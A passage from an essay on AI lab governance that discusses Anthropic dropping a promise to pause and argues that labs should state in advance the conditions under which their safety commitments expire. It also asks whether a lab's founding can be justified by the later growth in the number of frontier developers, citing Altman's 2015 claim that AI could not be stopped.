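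Stating the condition in advance makes an honest change much easier to recognise. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one critic complained online that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that if Anthropic had meant to keep it only while rivals adopted equivalents, it could have said so at the start. A defender replied that nobody should expect the first version of a new kind of policy to survive unchanged, and that a rigid rule can force a company into the wrong decision. The defender has a point about rigid rules, but an expiry condition would answer the critic without creating one, because the company could say from the start which facts would release it from its promise.

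### Justifications that become valid later

A justification can also be weak at the founding and become strong later. In the worked model, the safer newcomer raises the risk if it has one rival but lowers it if it has two to five. A lab that entered too early could therefore become useful once other developers arrived, as long as it hadn't drawn them in. A company that began with no interest in safety could become the most careful one left, either by improving or because its rivals got worse.

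Growth in the number of frontier labs supports keeping an existing lab open, but it can't show that the founders were right to start it, because they couldn't have known about that growth. Altman was guessing in 2015 when he said that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, even if a dozen companies would now carry on without OpenAI.
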